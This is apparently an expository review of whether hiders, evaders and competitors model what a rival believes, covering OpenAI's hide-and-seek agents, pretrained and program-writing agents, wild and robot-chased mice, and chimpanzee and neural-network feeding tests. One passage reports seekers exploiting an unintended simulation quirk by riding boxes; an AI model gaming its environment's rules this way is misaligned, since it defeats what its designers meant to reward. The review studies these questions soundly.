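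At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the first 40% were a preparation phase in which the seekers could not move and neither team scored. The only other term in the reward was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents were not directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps.

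Unlike the robot prey, these hiders could see a good deal. A hider received the position and velocity of only those agents and objects that were in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. It also had 30 range sensors that measured the distance to nearby surfaces. Its network compared the visible objects with one another and passed the result to a long short-term memory, a type of recurrent network that learns what to keep and what to discard. A hider could therefore remember a seeker that had gone behind a wall, and could in principle combine the seeker's position with the layout to work out roughly what the seeker had been able to see.

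The agents learned through self-play, using a standard method called proximal policy optimisation. After a batch of games, the method makes actions that turned out better than expected a little more likely, and limits how far the policy can change at once. A second network estimated the expected results, using information about hidden objects and agents that the policy choosing the moves never received.

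All the agents normally shared one set of network weights, so the same network played both hider and seeker. This might help a hider predict seekers, since its network can also play as one. But Baker and colleagues found that agents with separate weights went through the same stages, only less efficiently, so sharing weights was not essential to reaching them.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together, or against existing walls, and lock them to make a shelter. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to move a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. After only about 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelter.

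At around 380 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had not expected any further strategies to emerge. This one worked because the simulation let agents move a box they had grabbed even while standing on it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

Hiders could learn to lock ramps away before any seeker has moved without predicting what the seekers will do. In millions of earlier games, a loose ramp had often let a seeker into the shelter, which gave the hiders a run of −1 rewards. Training makes the moves that prevented this more common, whether or not the network represents the seekers at all. Learning to lock ramps also depended on batch size. OpenAI reports that agents trained on batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached that stage in the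 time allowed, while those trained on larger batches did.

### Why a locked shelter needs no belief model

A shelter that nobody can open or see into protects a hider even from a seeker that knows exactly where it is. In the game of two shelters and a screen, the evader's survival depended entirely on which shelter the pursuer chose to search. Suppose now that a search of the right shelter succeeds only with probability k. If the pursuer searches L with probability b, an evader in L survives with probability 1 − kb if it stays, and 1 − k(1 − b) if it moves to R. Moving therefore gains it

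k(2b − 1).

With b at 0.9 and k at 1, as in the original game, moving raises the evader's survival probability by 0.8, so knowing the pursuer's belief is very useful. If a stronger shelter lowers k to 0.05, the gain from moving is only 0.04. When k is 0, moving gains nothing, so the evader is not rewarded for estimating b.

After the running stage, each new hider strategy lowered k. Building shelters lowered it first, and the seekers raised it again by using ramps. The hiders then lowered it by locking the ramps, the seekers raised it by riding boxes, and the hiders lowered it again by locking the boxes. The hiders never needed to mislead the seekers about where they were. If the boxes and ramps made belief modelling less useful, the same game without them would be a better place to look for it, because a hider behind a plain wall is safe only until a seeker decides to look there.

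Baker and colleagues did not test whether their agents modelled other agents' beliefs. But they recognised that a rising score is little evidence of what agents have learned, and designed five further tasks to find out more. In one, an agent fixed in place watched boxes move out of sight and had to report how many had gone each way. In another, it had to find a box, lock it and return to where it started. The other three tasks were to lock boxes in an order the agent had to discover, move boxes to marked positions, and build a shelter around a cylinder.

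OpenAI retrained the hide-and-seek agents on each task and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents that had previously been rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did better on many of the tasks, but OpenAI says the improvement was not drastic. Although they had built shelters in many games, they could not readily use that skill in a new setting. OpenAI attributes this to the agents having learned their skills in an entangled form that was hard to adapt.

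Counting hidden boxes bears on zeroth-order belief because the agent has to keep track of things it can no longer see. But every task involved a single agent, with no other player who could hold a false belief, so even perfect scores would not have shown whether the hiders estimated what seekers believed.

A fairer test would run a trained hider through histories A and B of the shelter game, with two equally weak shelters. This would at least show whether the seeker's view affected the hider's choice, though a hider following a line-of-sight rule would also pass.

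### The same game with pretrained players

*AgentGarten*, a technical report published by MirroS Lab in October 2026, described a version of hide-and-seek for agents that had already learned a great deal from text and images. Each game had one hider and one seeker, which moved by writing short Python programs. They saw the scene only through first-person images, which a neural network generated from the underlying geometry. Neither received coordinates or the other's observations.

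These agents keep what they learn in a written playbook of short notes, each containing one lesson. The playbooks started empty. After every round of five games, the hider and the seeker each reviewed their own programs and what they had seen, then added notes for the next round. The hiders were moving panels to build shelters by round 4 (20 games), and the seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10 (50 games). One seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

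Baker and colleagues' 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million games to reach the same milestones, but *AgentGarten* warns against treating this as a ratio of learning speeds. The 2019 agents began with random weights and had to discover that boxes block a view. The pretrained agents already knew about walls, ramps and hiding, and may well have read descriptions of the 2019 experiment. They still had to learn how to act on this knowledge from imperfect images.

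Testing whether players model each other's beliefs is even harder here than in the original because the players took turns. The hider prepared the scene and then handed control to the seeker, so the hider could not act on anything the seeker had seen. A hider might still reason that a seeker will try the doorway first, but it would rely on a general expectation about seekers, and a rule such as "block the doorway" would work equally well.

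Unlike a network's weights, the playbooks can be read directly, so a researcher could check whether a hider's notes mention where the seeker will look or only which panel to push. *AgentGarten* presents the notes as a way for agents to improve and does not analyse them in this way. A note about the seeker's expectations would be weak evidence on its own, and a researcher would still have to remove it and see whether the hider's choices changed.

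### Evaders that people can read

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o, write the pursuers and evaders as programs. The model received the current programs and the result of a contest between them, then wrote a new program for one side. In the simplest version, it kept revising a single program per side. In other versions, it built up a collection and tried to add programs unlike those already there.

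The game was Car Tag, Isaacs's old problem of a car chasing a pedestrian on an open plane. The pursuer moved 0.01 units per step and the evader 0.006, but the pursuer could turn by at most about 5.7 degrees per step, while the evader could change direction freely. The pursuer had 1,000 steps to catch the evader, and the evader's score was the fraction of those steps it survived.

Dharna and colleagues started their search with a protean evader, which turned by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction every 20 steps. The best evaders the search produced were also simple. They used the pursuer's past positions to work out its direction of approach, predicted its next position and moved away from that point. The best pursuers did much more computation, including searching through possible future moves. In a tournament among the best programs, the strongest evaders performed as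 well as a good hand-written evader.

The successful evaders therefore had an opponent model, but it predicted the pursuer's position rather than its beliefs. Every program received both players' positions and the pursuer's heading, so the pursuer always knew where the evader was. In the notation of the shelter game, b is always 1 for the evader's true location. Because the pursuer could not be wrong about that location, an evader would learn nothing new by modelling the pursuer's belief about it. The players could be uncertain only about each other's next move.

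The printed programs are still useful because they show that an agent's description can be misleading. One evader always heads 67.5 degrees to one side of the line leading directly away from the pursuer. It is described as creating an imaginary obstacle near itself and calculating how to avoid it, which sounds like a fairly elaborate plan, but the obstacle cancels out of the trigonometry. The evader needs only the players' present positions, so its policy is reactive, and it is a sensible one against a car that turns slowly.

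Another evader learns during play from a reward it calculates for itself. The reward is minus its distance from the pursuer, so the evader scores higher as it gets closer, which is the opposite of what an evader should be rewarded for.

According to a comment in its code, the pursuer that searches ahead assumes that the evader will keep its present heading. The code actually uses the pursuer's heading, so it always predicts that the evader will run in the direction the pursuer is facing. The pursuer's results would not reveal this mistake, since its moves could be good anyway.

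If Dharna and colleagues added walls to Car Tag and gave each program only what its player could see, the same method would produce evaders that might need to track a pursuer's belief. Researchers could then read the code to tell a line-of-sight rule from a belief model, which they could not do from behaviour in the shelter game. A program with a line-of-sight rule would store a yes or no for whether the pursuer had a clear view, while one with a belief model would store a set of probabilities, update them from what the pursuer could see, and use them to choose its move.

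## Mice and simulated prey that double back

Dharna and colleagues could find out what their evaders were doing by reading the code, but researchers studying wild mice have to infer it from behaviour. That inference is risky, because two simulated prey animals hide from a pursuer or lead it astray even though their published rules contain nothing about what the pursuer believes.

### Wild mice beside a pipe

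d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Catch me if you can*, describe what wild mice did in wooden boxes near a forest outside Warsaw. Each box had a floor of 35 by 40 cm, a dish of chocolate cream in the middle, and only one way in or out, a plastic pipe 50 cm long. Infrared cameras recorded the mice for about seven months in total, over two periods far enough apart that no mouse could have lived through both.

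The cameras recorded 143 encounters involving black-striped mice. In 21 of them, a black-striped mouse in the box dodged to one side of the pipe's opening as another mouse came along the pipe. In the clearest cases, it stood still while the other mouse went past, then ran out through the pipe. In 4 of the 21 dodges (type A), the mouse had fled into the box from a chase outside. In the other 17 (type B), it was already in the box when it heard another mouse coming.

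d'Isa and colleagues think this may be intentional tactical deception, meaning that the mouse intends to mislead the other. On their account this requires a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. They contrast it with gulls that tap the ground to bring up worms, which have only learned that tapping produces food. They present their interpretation as a hypothesis.

Only three of the 21 cases included the full manoeuvre, which d'Isa and colleagues divided into three stages: hiding beside the pipe, staying still while the other mouse searches, and escaping while it is distracted. They counted hiding alone as a dodge, and in 12 cases the mouse did nothing more. In those cases, the newcomer backed out of the pipe, was friendly, or found the hider and attacked. Of the other nine mice, four stayed still during a search and eight escaped, so three did both.

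### A simpler rule for the dodges

Suppose a mouse stands beside the opening when another mouse is coming down the pipe, and runs out when the pipe is clear and the other mouse is far enough away. To follow this rule, the first mouse has to track the other mouse's position but not what the other mouse knows.

d'Isa and colleagues argue against instinct partly because evolution could not have prepared mice for the sound of feet in a plastic pipe. They add that a mouse fleeing by instinct should run to the far wall, away from the sound, whereas the dodgers moved towards it. But a mouse could apply a general tendency to stay near an exit in a box it had never seen before. The direction of movement is also partly built into the definition, since a mouse that ran to the far wall would not have counted as dodging. A better comparison would be how often mice ran to each part of the box when they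 heard another coming.

They also argue that instincts are common and rigid, while dodging was rare and its timing varied. The simple rule also produces variable timing, because the other mouse's movements vary. Dodging could have been rare because the mice were seldom frightened. Black-striped mice dodged in 8 of 22 encounters with other species but only 13 of 121 with their own, and most of the 8 were with yellow-necked mice, which are bigger and dominant.

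The case against learning is that the first dodges came on day 7 of one period and day 10 of the other, before any fights in the boxes could have taught the mice which spots were safe. Few mice would have practised at home either, because these species' burrows usually have several entrances. But mice can learn escape routes without fighting. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice explored a raised arena for about ten minutes before a frightening sound or sight sent them running for shelter. The direct path was a dead end, and they took one of the two open side paths 82% of the time. A week near the boxes allowed far more exploration than ten minutes in the arena, but d'Isa and colleagues did not tag the mice, so it is hard to know how often each dodger had visited.

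Their most interesting evidence is that the mice hid where the newcomer would have its back to them, and left when it was facing away. But when the newcomer comes out of the pipe and walks to the far wall, it has its back to the exit and is also about as far from it as the box allows. So the best place to avoid being seen is also the best place to leave from. Some mice switched sides while they waited. D'Isa and colleagues take this as a sign of flexibility, but both sides fit the simple rule equally well.

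A mouse could even learn to stay behind a chaser without considering what the chaser sees. In *Navigation in a Space With Moving Objects*, rats learned to avoid a zone in front of a moving robot, or to one side of it, because they received shocks there, not because of anything the robot could see.

Comparing the two types of dodge could test whether mice model beliefs. In type A, the chaser presumably expects to find a mouse in the box, while in type B the newcomer may not know that anyone is there. A mouse that models beliefs therefore has reason to treat a chaser as more likely to look round than a newcomer, even if both enter in the same way. The data from d'Isa and colleagues include only four type A dodges, too few to show whether the mice made this distinction.

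An experimenter could also test whether a mouse responds to the chaser's distance or to the direction of its gaze. A robot chaser could stop near the pipe with its back turned, or go to the far wall and turn to face the pipe. A mouse that uses distance should leave the pipe only when the robot is far away, and one that uses gaze only when the robot's back is turned. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* proposes using robots in tests like this, but notes that mice were less defensive towards a dummy rat than towards a live, anaesthetised one. Even a mouse that responds to gaze might be following a line-of-sight rule rather than modelling the chaser's beliefs.

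### A mouse that keeps its options open

The simulated mouse of Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, lives on a grid with a cat, an obstacle, food in one corner and a home that the cat can't enter. It dies if the cat reaches it or its energy runs out. Its designers do not reward it for eating, hiding or surviving. They reward it for keeping many possible futures open, by choosing actions that maximise

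V(s) = E[ Σ γ^t ( α H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t) ) ].

Here s is the current state, and E is an average over what may happen next. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. It is zero if only one outcome is possible and ln n if n outcomes are equally likely. The first H measures the variety of the mouse's actions, and the second measures the variety of the states they lead to. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

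In the game with the cat, α is 1 and β is 0, so only the variety of actions counts. In open space the mouse has nine moves, including staying put, so each step can add at most ln 9, or about 2.2. A dead mouse has only one option from then on, which adds nothing. The mouse avoids the cat and eats when it needs to because both keep its future choices open.

The best policy picks each move with probability proportional to e^(γV), where V is the average value of the states that move leads to. Suppose γV is 20 for a move to safety and 0 for a move into the cat's path. The mouse is e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely to choose safety as the cat's path. If two routes round the obstacle are equally good, it takes each equally often. The formula can therefore make the mouse almost perfectly predictable in danger and highly variable elsewhere.

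The mouse often teases the cat and then runs round the obstacle, and the cat follows, leaving the food unguarded. The mouse runs clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with a mouse that earned 1 point for each step it stayed alive and sometimes moved at random. That mouse also circled the obstacle, but went clockwise 90% of the time. The new objective explains why the routes vary, but an ordinary survival reward can also produce the circling.

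In the game Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call hide-and-seek, the mouse always knows exactly where the cat is. Its state consists of its own location, its energy and the cat's location. The cat in effect knows where the mouse is too, because its moves tend to bring it closer to the mouse's actual location. The cat therefore cannot hold a false belief about where the mouse is, and the mouse's state has no variable that could represent such a belief.

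The calculation includes the probabilities of the cat's moves, so the mouse has an opponent model. But the mouse's action probabilities depend only on the two locations and the energy level at that moment, so it is a reactive evader and would behave identically in histories A and B of the shelter game.

### Planning around a hidden predator

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020), simulated prey must cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety while a predator tries to catch it. The predator is on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. At each step it chases with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves at random. The prey often cannot see the predator, and in the cluttered version of the game, obstacles block both animals' views.

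While the predator is out of sight, the prey keeps a large set of guesses about the predator's location. After each step, the prey updates every guess using a model of how the predator moves, then discards any that put the predator in a cell the prey can see is empty. Suppose that, after an update, 40 of 100 guesses put the predator at the left end of a wall, 30 behind the middle and 30 behind the right end. If the prey can see that the left end is empty, it drops those 40 guesses, which leaves the middle and the right end with a probability of one half each.

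To choose a move, the prey draws a guess, simulates a series of moves by both animals and scores the result. It repeats this many times, up to 5,000 in the largest version, then favours the moves with the best average outcomes.

Mugan and MacIver compared this planner with a prey animal that acts from habit. The habitual prey picks a whole path that worked before and follows it to the end, even if the predator is in the way. They measured clutter as

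−f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f),

where f is the fraction of cells that contain obstacles. The planner survived significantly more often only when this was between 0.4 and 0.6, which means that obstacles filled roughly 8% to 15% of the grid.

In sparse or crowded grids, a few standard paths worked well, such as running along the edge. In moderately cluttered grids, the best route depended on what the predator did. There, the planner hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth to stay out of sight, and sometimes lured the predator away.

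The comparison shows that planning works better than following a fixed path, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of having a belief about the predator's location, because prey that only dodged a visible predator might also beat a fixed path. When Mugan and MacIver shortened the planner's view to between one and five cells in grids with many possible paths, it did no better than habit did with a long view. Its guesses about the predator's location were then often too spread out to make up for what it couldn't see.

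These guesses form a zeroth-order belief because they concern only where the predator is. The predator also has a belief about the prey. When it loses sight of the prey, it spreads the prey's last known position randomly across the grid and heads for a cell drawn from the result. But each state in the prey's plan contains only the two animals' locations, not where the predator expects the prey to be. In the shelter game, the planner would therefore do no better than the evader that remembers only the pursuer's position. It could tell A from B if each state also included the cell where the predator last saw the prey.

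### Live mice and robot predators

MacIver and colleagues have since built a similar contest for live mice. *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022) describes a six-sided arena 2.34 metres across, with obstacles, a water reward on the far side and a robot that blasts air at any mouse within 27.5 cm. When the robot can see the mouse, it drives towards the cell where it last saw the mouse. Otherwise it goes to a random cell that it can't see.

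Two mice made 230 crossings and avoided the air blast in 86% of them. Espinosa and colleagues then tested a computer-controlled agent against the same robot, and the agent performed about as well. Its planner, a more efficient variant of Mugan and MacIver's, considered new routes only where closed and open areas meet. In simulation, it needed about 100 imagined branches per decision to match the mice, compared with 175,000 for the standard method. An evader can therefore survive as often as a mouse in this task by planning around the robot's possible positions, without estimating what the robot believes.

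Lai, Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity*, looked more closely at how mice escape. When the robot was present, their eight mice took longer and more varied routes and paused more often near the entrance than after it was removed. All eight sometimes peeked round obstacles. All eight also showed what Lai and colleagues call baiting, in which a mouse saw the robot, retreated to a safe place, waited for the robot to approach and then ran past it by another route.

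Baiting resembles the wild mice's dodge and has a similarly simple explanation. The robot drives towards where it saw the mouse, at about a third of the mouse's speed, so any mouse that retreats and stays put will draw the robot away from the goal. Lai and colleagues say the mice might have been planning, or might have frozen in fear and then fled as the robot approached. Lai and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so it is hard to tell how often a retreat led to an escape.

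Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, trained reinforcement learning agents in a simulation of the arena. The agents succeeded about 80% of the time and mice 86%, but mice waited near the entrance and explored along walls and obstacles, while the agents took direct routes. The patterns of places they visited overlapped by only 20.9%.

Han and colleagues then changed the training to amplify the penalty for bad encounters and make the agents avoid actions whose value was uncertain. The overlap with the mice rose to 86.1%. Neither change gave the agents any information about what the robot believed, so greater caution can account for much of the mice's distinctive behaviour.

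Brain recordings offer more direct evidence of what a rodent represents. In *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach*, Calvin, Erickson and colleagues (2025) recorded place cells, neurons that fire for particular locations, in six rats that had to pass a robot to reach food. After the robot's first attack, some cells began to represent the area around the robot, even though the rats had been elsewhere when it attacked. The researchers also detected activity representing the robot's location while rats hesitated in the nest and just before they turned back on the track.

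This suggests that rats can represent a threat's location when they are away from it, which is the kind of information a zeroth-order belief requires. But the robot waited in a fixed bay and sometimes attacked when a rat crossed an invisible line. It did not search for the rats, so the task gave them no reason to represent the robot's beliefs about their location.

### Observations that would separate the mechanisms

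Three changes to a chase would help separate these mechanisms. An experimenter could offer two equally safe exits, one leading to a dead end and the other to open ground. They could show the pursuer either near the exit or far from it, then hide it. Or they could vary whether the pursuer sees the evader's last move while keeping the pursuer's path the same. The table assumes that the path-entropy mouse, like the exit rule, now responds only to a pursuer in view.

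| Evader | Dead end or open ground | Pursuer hidden, last seen near or far | Pursuer saw or missed the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exit rule | No preference | Same choice | Same choice |
| Path-entropy mouse | Prefers open ground | Same choice | Same choice |
| Mugan and MacIver's planner | No preference | Leaves more readily if far | Same choice |
| Models beliefs | No preference | Leaves more readily if far | Different choices |

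The robot arena would suit the last test well, because the robot's equivalent of a belief is simple and known. The experimenter could program the robot to always finish driving to the last cell where it saw the mouse. In the shelter game, the robot would then always go to L in history A and to R in history B.

After enough experience with the robot, a mouse that used what the robot had seen could escape every time, while one that tracked only the robot's position would escape half the time. As with trained networks, the experimenter would have to test the mouse with an unfamiliar way of blocking the robot's view, to make a line-of-sight rule a less likely explanation.

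## Competitive feeding tests of what a rival has seen

Since 2000, researchers have tested chimpanzees with competitive feeding, which is much like the robot chase proposed for mice but with food in place of shelter. A low-ranking chimpanzee (the subordinate) tries to get food that a higher-ranking one (the dominant) will take if it finds it. The subordinate does best by going where the dominant will not, so keeping track of what the dominant has seen can help it. Two groups have since adapted the test for neural networks, which lets them try far more variations than they could with animals.

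### What the dominant chimpanzee saw

In the first version, which Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, two chimpanzees waited on opposite sides of a middle room. An experimenter put one piece of food in the open and another on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where the dominant could not see it. Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than for the piece in the open. They had a small head start, so they could not wait to see where the dominant went. *Chimpanzees strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access to food* reports that on other occasions subordinates waited until the dominant had left or turned away, or greeted it in ways that seemed to distract it.

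*Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) tested whether a subordinate chimpanzee takes into account what a dominant has seen earlier, whereas the previous experiment concerned what the dominant could see at the time. The experimenter hid one piece of fruit behind one of two cloth bags, always on the subordinate's side, while the subordinate watched. In the uninformed condition, the dominant's door stayed closed while the fruit was hidden. In the misinformed condition, the dominant watched the fruit go behind one bag, then its door closed and the experimenter moved the fruit behind the other. Each condition had a control in which the dominant watched everything.

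The dominant's door was closed when the subordinate made its choice and stayed closed until the subordinate touched the floor of the middle cage. The subordinate therefore saw two bags, one piece of fruit and a closed door every time. Only the earlier events differed, as in histories A and B of the shelter game. The misinformed condition corresponds to B and its control to A.

Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with dominants. They got more of the fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed. In each comparison with a control, eight of the nine showed this effect and the other showed no difference. The subordinates did no better in later sessions than in earlier ones, so they probably did not learn what to do during the experiment.

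In a second experiment, one dominant watched fruit being hidden. During a 90-second delay, the experimenters either left it in place or swapped it for another dominant that had not seen the hiding. Subordinates got more fruit when they faced the replacement. The hiding procedure was the same in both conditions, so it could not explain the difference.

A subordinate might also avoid food because a dominant has stared at it, without considering what the dominant knows. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a game by Kaminski and colleagues that counts against this explanation. Two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets, two of which held food. Both had watched an experimenter put food in one bucket, but only the subject had seen food put in the other. When the competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight, the subject avoided the food that both had seen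 hidden, which was probably gone. When the subject chose first, either piece was a reasonable choice.

Hare and colleagues were cautious about saying that chimpanzees understand beliefs. They suggested that a subordinate might "rewind the tape", remembering what the dominant saw and acting as if it were looking at that scene now. In both of their main conditions, the subordinate should take the fruit, whether the dominant knows nothing about it or thinks it is in the wrong bag. An animal that registered only that the dominant had not seen the fruit reach its present place would pass both tests.

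Call and Tomasello (2008) later concluded that chimpanzees understand what others perceive and know, but that there was not yet evidence that they understand false beliefs.

### Food that a rival leaves behind

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, repeated the 2000 tests with seven chimpanzees and objected to measuring what the subordinate had eaten by the end of a trial. The subordinate may get the hidden food because the dominant took the visible piece and left, so this measure reveals little about what the subordinate was trying to do. Its first choice, before the dominant enters, is more informative.

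In their main replication, subordinates again got the hidden piece more often than the visible one, but they were no more likely to reach for it first. Two revised versions gave the same result for first reaches. In one of these, the subordinate reached through a hole in a transparent door, safe from the dominant until it had picked up some food. Subordinates in this version chose before the dominant's release on 97% of trials, so fear of acting could no longer explain why they didn't prefer to reach for the hidden piece first.

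The same objection applies to part of the 2001 study. A misinformed dominant is likely to check the wrong bag, which gives the subordinate more time to get the fruit even if the subordinate behaves as it does in the control. Hare and colleagues also recorded how often subordinates held back from the bags, a measure that depends less on the dominant's mistakes. Subordinates held back significantly less often when the dominant was uninformed than when it had seen the hiding. When the dominant was misinformed, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant, so the evidence is weakest in the condition that involves a false belief.

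Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also suggested why a chimpanzee might prefer food behind a barrier without considering what others can see. Low-ranking animals often feed along walls and other structures because dominants take the food in the open. To test this, they turned the barrier sideways, so that the food was still beside the barrier but visible to both animals. Five of the six subordinates reached first for this food more often than for the food in the open. When the barrier hid the food, four of the six favoured the hidden food. Neither preference was statistically significant, and the preference for food beside the sideways barrier was weaker when they repeated the experiment. They concluded that their results did not support either explanation.

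In their replication, they placed the two pieces of food closer together than Hare and colleagues had, because a draft of the 2000 paper gave the wrong distance. They accept that the 2001 experiments could count against feeding along structures as an explanation, because the fruit in those experiments was behind a bag in every condition. *Vicarious representation* reports that researchers have since replicated the original preference with sufficient controls.

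Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, still doubts that further controls can settle the matter, because an animal's representations of what it perceives can explain every result so far. He adds that the supposedly new situations in these experiments are never meaningfully new, because the animal must connect them to something it already knows.

### From food to shelters

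Competitive feeding carries over to pursuit because the subject's payoff has the same form. If the dominant goes to a piece of food with probability d, a subordinate that chooses that piece gets it with probability 1 − d, just as an evader that stays in L survives with probability 1 − b. Both gain by exploiting a rival's false belief. The main difference is that the pursuer is looking for the evader, so the evader's movements help form the belief it might exploit.

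The test also works only if the rival acts on what it has seen. In a third experiment, Hare and colleagues hid two pieces of fruit, and in the main conditions the dominant lacked correct information about one of them. The subordinates showed no clear preference for that piece. Many dominants had begun to follow the subordinate, in 34% of trials overall, so what they had seen made little difference to where they went. Hare and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the result, and the greater load on the subordinate's memory as another. Similarly, if a pursuer in the shelter game simply followed the evader, the evader could gain nothing from knowing the pursuer's belief.

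Derek Penn and Povinelli proposed a more systematic version with three stages in 2007. The subject first chooses between a large and a small treat with no rival present. Then a dominant rival appears that sees everything and always takes the large treat, so the subject learns to take the small one. In the third stage, the rival misses some events, and the subject faces at least eight tasks. Each task has a close counterpart. For example, the rival may see an event in one task and miss it in the other. A subject that has only learned to leave the large treat to its rival will fail whenever the rival does not know where that treat is.

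### A learner that responds to present sight

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an artificial subordinate on a task modelled on the 2000 experiment. The subordinate moved around a grid that also held one piece of food and a dominant agent. The reward for eating the food was +1000 if the dominant could not see the food and −1000 if it could. Each time step reduced the reward by 0.1, and an episode ended after 100 steps if the subordinate had not eaten.

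The subordinate's network included a long short-term memory, the same type of recurrent network as in OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. It estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + [A(s, a) − max A(s, a′)].

V is the value of the state if the agent acts well, and A scores each action. The maximum is over all possible actions a′, so the bracket is zero for the best action and negative for the others. The agent chose the action with the highest Q, apart from some random moves during training. Training lasted 20 million steps.

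Labash and colleagues tested whether the form of the input mattered. With allocentric input, the agent saw the grid as on a map with north always at the top. With egocentric input, it saw everything relative to its position and heading, so the scene rotated when it turned. Its moves could also be allocentric (go north) or egocentric (go forward), which gave four combinations.

The researchers first removed the navigation and trained a version of the network on labeled examples to report whether the dominant could see the food. The network was more than 90% accurate after four passes through the data with allocentric input, but reached only about 83% after 20 passes with egocentric input.

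In the full task, the best agent had egocentric input and egocentric moves. It took the food in 93.38% of the cases where it should and left it in 99.3% of the cases where it should not. An agent with allocentric input and allocentric moves did so in 78.49% and 95.89% of those cases. An egocentric agent that sees food ahead can step forward, whichever way it is facing, while the others have to work out which move leads towards the food. The weakest agent took unseen food only 32.59% of the time. The paper's text also describes this agent as fully allocentric, which conflicts with the 78.49%. Other results in the paper suggest that the lower figure belongs to the agent with egocentric input and allocentric moves.

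These scores measure how well an agent responds to what the dominant can see now. The dominant did not learn, move or compete for the food. The program calculated the reward from the dominant's present field of view, so the reward did not depend on what the dominant had seen earlier or where it expected the food to be. The food also stayed in one place, so the dominant could not form a false belief about its location. A rule that depends only on what a rival can see now would treat histories A and B of the shelter game alike.

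The rule for working out whether the dominant sees the food is also very simple. The dominant could see long distances across a 180-degree field of view, and there were no obstacles. When it faced north, whether it saw the food depended on whether the food was north of it, and the other three directions worked the same way. Four comparisons between positions are therefore enough, except for handling the edges of the field of view. The subordinate needed memory mainly because it could lose sight of the dominant or the food as it turned.

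Psychologists use the term "level 1 perspective taking" for knowing what another individual can see. Children and chimpanzees manage this without training on the test, but the agents had practised the same task for thousands of episodes, so Labash and colleagues call the agents' achievement only level 0.

### Two treats, five boxes and an opponent that misses things

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) presents a test in which the opponent can hold a false belief. A player and an opponent face each other across a row of five boxes. A large treat and a small treat each appear briefly before going into a box. Up to two swaps may follow, in which a treat moves to another box or the two treats change places. A wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view of these events, and the player can see when it does.

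Both are then released. The opponent is closer to the boxes, so it wins if they choose the same one. It goes for the best treat it knows about and assumes nothing moved while its view was blocked. If it never saw a treat placed or moved, it is uninformed about that treat. If it saw the treat but missed a later move, it is misinformed. An opponent that knows of neither treat goes to the closest box, which keeps its behaviour predictable.

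The opponent can see zero, one or two placements. There can be up to two swaps, of which it sees some, all or none, giving six possibilities. The three placement options and six swap options combine into 18 basic sets of tasks. Varying details such as which treat comes first and which one moves produces 296 different orderings of events. Varying the timing of the events and the boxes involved brings the total to 47,040 trials, some with an opponent and some without.

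A line-of-sight rule is not enough for one type of trial, which Michelson and colleagues illustrate. In this numbered version, the large treat goes into box 2 while the wall blocks the opponent's view. The wall comes down, and the opponent sees the small treat go into box 4. The wall goes up again, and the treats change places, leaving the large one in box 4 and the small one in box 2.

The opponent does not know that the large treat exists and thinks the small one is still in box 4. It therefore goes to box 4 for the small treat and gets the large one by accident. The player should take the small treat from box 2, even though the opponent never saw the large one.

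The table compares three rules on this trial and three others. In those other trials, the opponent sees the large treat go into box 2 and the small one into box 4.

| Rule | Opponent sees everything | Opponent misses the large treat's move to an empty box | Opponent misses the treats changing places and then changing back | Opponent makes both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the small treat | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
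| Take the large treat unless the opponent saw its latest move or placement | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Record where the opponent last saw each treat, and predict its choice | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The last rule meets the definition of belief modelling in this game because the opponent's belief is only a record of where it last saw each treat. The rule would fail against an opponent that allowed for moves it hadn't seen, or learned about them in another way. *Standoff* therefore tests whether a player can track an opponent's belief when the opponent gets information only by sight.

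### Training on some beliefs and testing on others

Michelson and colleagues grouped the trials with an opponent by what it believed about each treat. Each belief could be true, false or absent, which gives nine combinations for the two treats. They divided the trials without an opponent by the same nine combinations, using what an opponent would have believed, which made 18 groups in total.

Their network combined convolutional layers, which process images, with a long short-term memory. It had no component designed to represent beliefs. They trained it with supervised learning, showing it the events and giving it the correct box as a label. It did not move, compete or learn from rewards. With five boxes, random guessing is 20% accurate.

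The networks scored at least 97% on the groups they had trained on, including when training covered all 18. This shows that a fairly small network can fit the task, but not that it could handle a kind of belief missing from its training. Training on all 18 groups used 1.28 million examples, so each of the 47,040 trials appeared about 27 times on average.

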